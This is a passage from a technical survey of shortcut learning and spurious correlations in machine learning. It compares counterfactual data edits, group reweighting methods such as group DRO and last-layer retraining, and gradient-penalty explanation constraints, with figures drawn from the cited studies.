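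Workers rewrote either the hypothesis or the premise to fit each of the other two answers, which gave four new pairs for every original. The same hypothesis now appeared with several answers, depending on the premise. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary test pairs after training on original pairs, and 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that mixed original and new pairs. BERT, which saw both sentences, scored 44.6% on pairs with edited premises after training on originals and 64.6% after training on the mixed set, but its score on ordinary test pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

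### The dispute over edited text

Kaushik and colleagues tested the inference models only on SNLI pairs and edited versions of them. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman asked whether the edits would also help on other text. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested each resulting model on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources.

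Training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals but no better than training on the equally large ordinary set. On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, it worked worse than both. Huang and colleagues point out that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. They see no obvious reason to collect edits for training if an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, though they still think edits are useful for testing. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal had found much the same for reading comprehension.

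Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor who wants a contradiction changes "eating" to "drinking". The two examples differ only in the verb, so the model learns to rely on verbs. The word "two" appears in both examples, which have opposite labels, so it seems as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. A model trained this way may miss the contradiction when the hypothesis mentions three children.

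Joshi and He show this in a linear model with two groups of core features and one group of spurious features. With no edits, the best-fitting model uses all three groups. If the edits change all the core features, the weights on the spurious features drop to zero, as intended. If they change only the first group of core features, the second group also gets a weight of zero. When the edited features carry a small enough part of the signal, this model does worse than one trained without edits.

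They found a similar pattern in real data when they sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The columns show accuracy on test pairs made with each type of edit.

| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
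| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on tests with that kind of edit and lowered it on tests with other kinds. Results varied by several points between runs, which could explain the smaller differences but probably not the drop from 69.3% to 55.0%. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. Joshi and He also found that the edits strengthened two shortcuts already present in SNLI.

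One reply is that edits still identify the right words, even if they miss some. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered an SVM's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. So the edited words were the ones that mattered on new kinds of text, while some of the others did slight harm there. Words picked automatically, by attention or gradients, showed no such pattern.

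They also compared human edits with four programs that rewrite positive text as negative and vice versa. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training on human edits but only 78.4% with the best program, which was lower than the 80.0% it scored after training on the original reviews alone. The programs date from before 2021 and are a weak test of what today's language models could do, so the result is probably better evidence that good edits help than that humans need to write them.

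These results don't really address the objection from Joshi and He, who accept that the edited words matter but say there are too few kinds of edit. Joshi and He suggest having a language model propose varied edits for people to label, or changing the training so that the model relies less on the edited features. Later work has tried similar approaches. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal, to get richer text. *PairCFR* (2024) keeps the human-edited pairs but adds contrastive learning, in which the model also learns by comparing examples with each other.

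The amount of data and the strength of the model seem to explain a good part of the disagreement. Joshi and He found that training on edited pairs worked better on MNLI than training on ordinary pairs when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, but worse with more. BERT, the weaker model, did about equally well with both (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without), while RoBERTa did better without edits (73.8%) than with them (70.0%). RoBERTa had been pretrained on more text, and may already have picked up most of what it could learn from the edits.

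### How careless edits create new cues

Another problem with editing pictures is that the edits usually leave a visible trace. Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of the objects in them. A classifier trained on it detected 86.6% of the tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% of those in pictures without. When the researchers hid the people in pictures that contained both a person and a racket, the classifier's answer changed 63% of the time.

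The obvious correction, adding those same pictures to the training data with a grey box over each person, could replace one shortcut with another. Every picture with a grey box would contain a racket, so the classifier could learn that grey boxes mean rackets.

Plumb and colleagues propose SPIRE, a method that chooses edits so that neither people nor traces of editing predict the label. Suppose half of 200 pictures contain a racket, and people appear in 90% of the pictures with rackets and 10% of those without. An earlier method removes either the racket or the person at random wherever it can.

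| Pictures | Original | After random removal | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

After random removal, 62% of the pictures with people contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so the presence of a person still predicts a racket. SPIRE makes both figures 50%. It creates 80 new pictures with only a racket, 40 by hiding people and 40 by adding rackets to pictures that had neither. It creates 80 new pictures with only a person in the same way. Exactly half of the 80 pictures with a hidden object contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with an added object, so a grey box doesn't help a model predict the label.

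This balance isn't always possible. If people and rackets rarely appeared together in the original pictures, SPIRE would add objects only to make pictures with both, and remove objects only to make pictures with neither. Every picture with an added object would then contain a racket, and no picture with a removed object would.

In tests on pairs of strongly correlated objects, SPIRE was more accurate than five earlier methods, including the penalties of Ross and colleagues and of Rieger and colleagues. Plumb and colleagues suspect that one reason is that SPIRE is designed to avoid introducing new cues, but they didn't test this separately. One of their experiments suggests that the method can still work when it does introduce such a cue. The task was to tell runways from streets, and the classifier relied on aeroplanes. A runway picture kept its label when a grey box covered the aeroplane,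 so the boxes predicted the label as well as the aeroplanes had. Even so, average precision (a summary score for detection) rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on a balanced mix of pictures. The test pictures were unedited, so no grey boxes could mislead the classifier.

On the full COCO dataset, the gains were much smaller. Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these patterns were negative, such as a cat making the classifier less likely to report a tie. After SPIRE corrected all 29 at once, average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced pictures but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on ordinary COCO pictures. A person still had to decide which patterns were spurious, and the method relied on existing outlines of the objects.

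### Letting other models find the feature

Language models and image generators can do some of this work. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) starts with a classifier trained in the ordinary way and picks some of the pictures it gets right. One model writes a caption for each picture, and GPT-4 lists the objects and background mentioned in the caption, leaving out the class. Other models then erase one object at a time or replace the background. If the classifier now gets the picture wrong, ASPIRE counts the removed object or background as a possible shortcut. It takes the most frequent of these possible shortcuts for each class, fine-tunes an image generator on the edited pictures, and adds the generator's output to the training data.

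Ghosh and colleagues report that this improved the worst-group accuracy of existing training methods by 1% to 38% across four datasets, without group labels. But their generator, Stable Diffusion, had shortcuts of its own. It usually generated dogs when they asked for a dog sled, and often even when they asked for a sled without a dog, so they first fine-tuned it on edited pictures.

ASPIRE still depends partly on naming, because the class name determines what GPT-4 leaves alone, and everything else in the caption is treated as a possible shortcut. That suits dog sleds, but it could fail on the wildlife camera images, where ASPIRE might treat a useful habitat as a shortcut.

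*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted features. It searches each training picture for the regions whose removal would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, blurs and flattens those regions, and trains the classifier to give the original label anyway. A classifier that recognises a swan only by its head, for example, also has to learn the neck and the wings. With CLIP, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on the standard ImageNet photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object. An older type of network improved only from 36.8% to 38.4% on the artistic versions and stayed about level on photographs.

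This method depends on explanations again, so it gives up one advantage of changing the data. When Chen and colleagues used a cruder kind of heat map to choose the regions, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell slightly below that of ordinary training. The way they filled in the regions also mattered more than the search, which accounted for about 3 of CLIP's 18 points on the artistic pictures.

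The method also can't distinguish a core feature from a spurious one. In the perfectly matched bird pictures, a classifier would have to learn whichever feature it didn't already rely on, the bird or the lake. This makes the classifier use more of the picture, which often helps, but it doesn't specify the intended rule.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some of the newest evidence comes from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Three such models had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. When the researchers told them to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three went to pick up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but different teams had recorded them in different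 settings. The models had apparently learned to choose the task from the setting and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly the setting reveals the task. Suppose two teams record separate datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each dataset tasks and viewpoints vary independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between task and viewpoint in the combined data is

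4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each team records one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each records four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link drops to 1/3. Any overlap between the datasets can weaken it further.

In a test on a real robot arm with two cameras, the training data paired each camera with one object and one instruction. When the pairing was swapped, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task paired with the camera in training. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success on the swapped pairs to 75%, and the robot stopped choosing its task based on the camera. Using another model to generate each picture from the other camera's viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

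The result with the third object is surprising because the new recordings didn't include either of the swapped pairs. A robot could still have fitted all the training data by reading the instruction only when it mentioned the third object and going by the camera otherwise. The new recordings only made this shortcut less convenient than always reading the instruction. So new data can sometimes work without covering every missing case, though the data didn't guarantee that here.

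More variety can also make generalization worse. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly. They therefore recommend keeping hard-to-vary factors fixed and varying the important ones independently of each other. To follow that advice, data collectors have to know in advance which factors a robot might use as a shortcut.

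## A view in between: label the feature and reweight the data

Sometimes a developer knows what the shortcut is but can't collect or edit any more examples. If a few existing examples break the correlation, the developer can make those count for more. Someone names the feature once for the whole dataset, such as whether each bird is over water or land, and labels every example for it. These labels and the class labels together divide the data into groups. The training procedure then changes how much each group counts without changing the pictures.

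Here a person names the feature, as they would with a mask. Naming it only changes how much the model's errors on labelled examples count, as adding data does, and doesn't require an explanation.

### Training for the worst group

The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO, in the version Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimises the largest average loss of any group:

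max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In the made-up set of 1,000 birds, the background rule misclassifies 5% of all pictures but 100% of the waterbirds on land. If the loss simply counts errors, the rule's loss is 0.05 under ordinary training and 1, the worst possible value, under group DRO. The group labels aren't an input to the model, so it doesn't need them to classify new pictures.

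The training procedure keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1 again. Then it updates the model to reduce the loss on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

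Suppose all four bird groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1. The procedure draws a waterbird on land, and the model has a loss of 2 on it because it relies on the background. The group's weight rises to 0.25 · exp(0.2) = 0.305, or 0.289 after rescaling, while the other three fall to 0.237. A waterbird over water with a loss of 0.02 would have raised its group's weight only to 0.2504. Groups that the model keeps getting wrong therefore gain weight until the model improves on them.

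A simpler option is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This worked almost as well on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. It failed on MultiNLI (the MNLI sentence pairs from the previous section), where the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. Fixed weights scored 64.8%, below ordinary training at 66.4% and far below group DRO at 77.7%. Some groups are harder to learn, so equal weights don't produce equal losses. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for some models no fixed weights give the group DRO solution.

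### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO can do very little for a network that has memorized its training set, because even the largest group average loss is then close to zero, leaving little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularization to limit how closely the network could fit the training data. On Waterbirds, they made the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger or stopped training after one pass through the data.

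They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
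| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization made ordinary training worse. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and errors in a small group raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty, the ordinary Waterbirds network classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

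Models also generalise less well on small groups. For the Waterbirds network trained with the strong penalty and group DRO, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy on the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

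### Discarding most of the data

A cruder method is subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 out of 4,795, yet it works surprisingly well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared subsampling with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with subsampling, 80.5% with group DRO and 73.5% with ordinary training. Most of the accuracy gap between subsampling and group DRO came from MultiNLI, where they scored 68.9% and 78.0%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO.

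Subsampling probably works because it reduces the advantage of memorising the exceptions. In the full Waterbirds set, a network that uses the background has to memorise only 240 exceptions, and giving them more weight doesn't change that number. In the subsample, the background is wrong for half of the pictures, so using it doesn't reduce how many the network has to memorise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making networks larger increased worst-group error under reweighting but reduced it under subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting.

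The gains from all these methods depend on how well researchers tuned ordinary training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for group DRO and 89.1% for subsampling. Much of the improvement reported elsewhere may therefore come from using group labels to choose the settings.

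### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network had evidently learned the shape of the bird nearly as well, even though it could have classified its training pictures by background alone.

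"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" concludes that much of the problem lies in the last layer, which combines the features found by the rest of the network into an answer. Its method, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only this set needs group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

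| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer takes minutes, and there is only one setting to tune. But the networks in this table were all pretrained on large general datasets, which may have supplied some of the core features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

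Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which would make group labels unnecessary. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the balance of each set separately. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. So the method seems to work mainly for the same reason as subsampling, but it needs far fewer labels.

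### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

Labelling every example for the spurious feature can be expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups without those labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) first train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time. At this stage it tends to rely on the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many of the examples where the shortcut fails. They then train a second model on the same data, with each misclassified example repeated several times.

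On Waterbirds, the first model's mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of all the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Across the same four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. When the researchers swapped each mistake for a random example from the same group, accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed (86.0%), so the mistakes seem to matter mostly because of the groups they come from.

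However, the method still relied on group labels in the validation set, the held-out examples used to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%. Someone therefore still has to know what the spurious feature is, though they may need to label it in only about a hundred pictures.

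Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence in all seven methods they tested, including ordinary training. Without group labels in the validation set, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. In their comparison, *Just Train Twice* averaged 74.1%, hardly better than well-tuned ordinary training at 73.5%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses group labels to choose the final version of every model it compares, including those from methods designed to do without them.

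A newer variant, automatic feature reweighting, combines guessing with last-layer retraining. As Hill and colleagues describe it, the method weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct answer and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99, before a correction for class size. This gives more weight to rare groups without anyone labelling them, but Hill and colleagues still expect a properly balanced held-out set to do at least as well.

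An example can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as blur in a photo of a bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common scores for an example's difficulty or importance depend largely on the spurious features and don't reflect how hard the core features are. They score the two separately and use both scores to select training examples. They report that ordinary training on the selected examples, sometimes only 10% of the original data, beats leading correction methods.

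### How the methods hold up in recent tests

The standard datasets are fairly easy for group methods, because even their smallest groups have dozens or hundreds of examples. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a harder case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In most of their nine tests, each rare group had only 8 training and 2 validation pictures. Averaged over the nine tests, mean accuracy across groups was 64.7% before correction, 68.8% after last-layer retraining and 71.3% after group DRO.

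Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that adds data, reached 84.1%. It edits each picture until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. The teacher could be a human expert, but in these tests it was another model, trained on balanced data.

This comparison probably overstates the weakness of group methods. Bender helped devise the winning method. For lack of data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on pictures that the network had usually already fitted perfectly, and they applied group DRO only after the network had learned the shortcut. Last-layer retraining did much better on a set of ovary images with 93 training examples in the smallest group, where it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the winning method's 83.9%.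 The tests do show that these methods become unreliable with very few rare examples. With two validation pictures per group, accuracy in a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing settings.

Larger pretrained models haven't clearly made the methods unnecessary. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network than those in most of these experiments. With ordinary training, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% or 69.9%, depending on the pretraining dataset. The paper's correction method raised both to between 86% and 87%. But *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) starts from a vision transformer that already scored 89.3% with ordinary training, so the type of network alone doesn't determine the result.

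CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, can show large gaps too. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adapted one version of CLIP to new tasks by learning the text prompt from examples. On one dataset, the adapted model averaged 81.3% but scored 40.3% on its worst group. For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT on MultiNLI. Better pretraining seems to help in some cases, but a developer can't count on it. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

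Researchers have also started to apply group DRO to the post-training of large language models. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats each source of training data as a group and tries to keep the model from doing badly on any of them. The source on which the model does worst changes as it learns, and existing ways of tracking that source can be too slow or too intrusive for large training systems. This use of group DRO protects performance on the weaker sources without naming a shortcut.

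### When no example breaks the correlation

All of these methods need some examples that break the correlation. The perfectly matched bird pictures have none, so group DRO could compare only two groups. The background rule gets both right. Subsampling to the size of the smallest group would leave no pictures. The first model in *Just Train Twice* could still make mistakes, but none would be on a waterbird on land.

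Last-layer retraining relaxes the requirement slightly, because the rare examples can all be in the small held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining on images made of two halves, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the halves matched perfectly in training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on their worst group. Retraining the last layer on balanced examples recovered high accuracy when the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. So even with balanced examples, a developer can't be sure that the network learned the core feature. If there are no balanced examples, the developer has to make some or use a penalty that doesn't need them.

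The choice between masks, new data and group labels depends partly on which examples exist and partly on how much work a person can do. A mask may require outlining part of every picture, and a counterfactual example may require rewriting a whole review, while a group label is a single entry per example. The approaches also differ in what happens when that person misses an unwanted feature or names a useful one as unwanted. For example, balancing the backgrounds does nothing about a watermark that nobody labelled, and it can discard useful information about habitat.

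The most basic disagreement is over whether naming a feature changes what the model does. Group labels and added examples both change which answers are rewarded in training, but a penalty might change only the explanation.

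## Does suppressing a feature in the explanation stop the model from using it?

The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues measures a model's sensitivity to marked pixels only at the training examples and only for tiny changes. Replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest is a large change, so a model could have a zero gradient for the background in every training picture and still classify birds by their background.

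In the small bird model, the penalty can fall to zero while the model still uses only the background. If b is the background number (+1 for water, −1 for land), the background-only version gives each picture a score of 4b. Suppose the score is instead 4 · sin(πb/2). It is still 4 over water and −4 over land, so the ordinary loss is still 0.018, and the model still mislabels every waterbird on land. But the sine curve peaks at b = 1 and bottoms out at b = −1, so its slope is zero at both points, and the penalty falls from 14.9 to exactly 0. This requires a nonlinear model, such as a neural network.

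### Flat at every training point

Heo and colleagues produced the same effect in a small network. They trained it to classify points in a plane and wanted it to ignore vertical position, so the class boundary should have been a pair of vertical lines. When they penalized the vertical gradient, the boundary was close to vertical at every training point but curved overall. It straightened only when they also added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

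They then analysed the problem for Gaussian processes, a way of fitting functions in which the developer sets in advance how sharply the function may bend, written here as s. In their first theorem, the gradient for the unwanted feature is zero at every training point, yet changing that feature by δ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ · s. Only a very small s makes this effect small. Developers of neural networks usually can't smooth one feature at a time, so smoothing also makes the model less able to use the features it should.

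The second theorem covers a model trained to give the right answer even when the unwanted feature changes. Its output can change by at most

2 · C · s · d · F

where d is the largest distance, along the unwanted feature, from any possible input to the nearest training point, and F is the largest output. C is the largest distance, again along that feature, from any possible input to the nearest one on which this training succeeded. If training succeeds for every value of the feature, C is 0 and the output can't change at all, however sharply the function may bend. The proof of the first theorem uses approximations, and neither theorem is about deep networks, so they are better as an explanation of the curved boundary than as a guarantee.

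More elaborate explanations can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the model's output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that score every feature so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an example and its average output on some reference inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, both do this. If the model has only one feature, that feature's score is the whole difference. The score is therefore zero whenever the output for the example equals the reference average, even if a small change to the feature would change the output sharply.

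Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, using such scores to predict how the model responds to a change in a feature can't in general do better than random guessing. Plain gradients are accurate for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and looking at what the model does.

### Turning a mask into altered copies

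Heo and colleagues do something similar during training. They treat a mask as a description of the changes that a model should withstand, and minimise

loss(f(x), y) + α · max loss(f(x + ε·m), y)

Here m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for all others, and α sets the weight of the second term. The maximum is over all changes ε in which no pixel's value changes by more than κ. So the second term is the highest loss that such changes to the marked pixels can cause with the label held fixed.

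In the bird model, κ = 2 is enough to turn water into land. The worst copy of a waterbird over water is therefore a waterbird on land, still labelled "waterbird". A developer would add the same picture by hand to break the correlation. The person has only named the background, but the training procedure uses that name to make new data. With κ = 0.1, the copies are almost useless, since the sine model's worst loss rises only from 0.018 to 0.019.

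Finding the worst change exactly is too hard in a real network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked pixels and averages the loss. Another nudges the marked pixels seven times in the direction that raises the loss, to find a harmful change. The last, interval bounds, passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer. The resulting range is certain to contain every possible output, and the network trains on the worst output in it. This range becomes too loose in big networks, so Heo and colleagues advise using interval bounds only in networks with fewer than four layers.

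Random noise has a weakness that they work out in a linear model. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer y, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are then

irrelevant features: 1/(D + K) each

relevant feature: K/(D + K)

With K = 10 and a single irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of 10/11, as the developer would want. With 100 irrelevant features, it gets only 10/110, or 9%, and the irrelevant ones together get 91%, because averaging 100 noisy copies cancels most of the noise. Their average has a noise variance of 1/100, so it predicts y better than the relevant feature, which has a noise variance of 1/10.

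Noise that moved all 100 copies by the same amount wouldn't cancel, and by the same reasoning the relevant feature would keep its weight of 10/11. So changing a marked region as a whole, for example by giving a grey square a new shade, should help if done instead of adding separate noise to each pixel.

### Altered copies and gradient penalties together

The table gives worst-group accuracy in the tests by Heo and colleagues. They used the hard version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. The leaf images come from the sugar beet study by Schramowski and colleagues, and the background of each test image was replaced by an average colour.

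| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On Decoy MNIST, neither the gradient penalty nor interval bounds work well alone, but together they almost solve the problem. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients for the decoy half of each training image. Their typical size was much smaller with the penalty (0.0023) than with interval bounds (6.7). But relative to the gradients for the digit half, they were larger with the penalty (0.26) than with interval bounds (0.05). The penalty had made the network less sensitive to everything, and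 the decoy still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. Interval bounds kept the network sensitive to the digit but didn't fully suppress the decoy, probably because so many pixels revealed the answer.

Using integrated gradients instead of plain gradients as the explanation in the penalty didn't help. Worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST was only 17.6%.

Heo and colleagues also added noise to the backgrounds of the leaf images, which moved them further from the training examples. With mild noise, the network trained with the gradient penalty alone had a worst-group accuracy of 66.1%, about the same as the 67.2% for worst-case search plus the penalty. With the heaviest noise, accuracy fell to 34.8% for the penalty alone and 50.8% for the combination. We would expect this larger gap if the penalty mostly flattens the function close to the training examples.

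They found a similar difference when they adapted a network already trained on ImageNet to six ImageNet classes. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, and adding noise to the marked regions lowered it further to 82.2%. Combining worst-case search with the penalty gave 94.6% accuracy without noise and 93.8% with it. However, the combination slows training more. On the skin images, training took 7 times as long as usual with both, compared with 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty alone.

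### Fewer false alarms and more missed cancers

The skin images are the most realistic of these tests, and the results on them are much less encouraging. The worst-group scores don't show the results on the cancer images, none of which have a coloured patch.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
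| Worst-case search | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The gradient penalty helped with benign images that had no patch, but the network missed many more cancers. A plausible reason is that a network relying on the patch tends to classify images without one as cancer. Relying on the patch less would reduce these false alarms, but would also lead the network to classify some real cancers as benign.

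If so, the penalty mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another. The average of the first and last columns measures how well the network separates cancers from benign lesions without a patch. It was about 68% with ordinary training, 65% with the gradient penalty and 70% with search and penalty. Three runs are too few to settle this, especially since the cancer figure for the gradient penalty had a standard deviation of 11.3 points.

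The high scores on benign images with a patch aren't reassuring either. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in the color of average skin, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with bounds and penalty. Networks trained to withstand changes to the patch still seemed to use it quite heavily, although these figures varied a lot between runs and the painting itself may have caused some of the errors. There is no matching figure for ordinary training, so it's hard to know how much the methods reduced this dependence.

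### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

The loss behind the variants that Ghitu and colleagues tested, which they call R4 for "robustly right for the right reasons", is

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖

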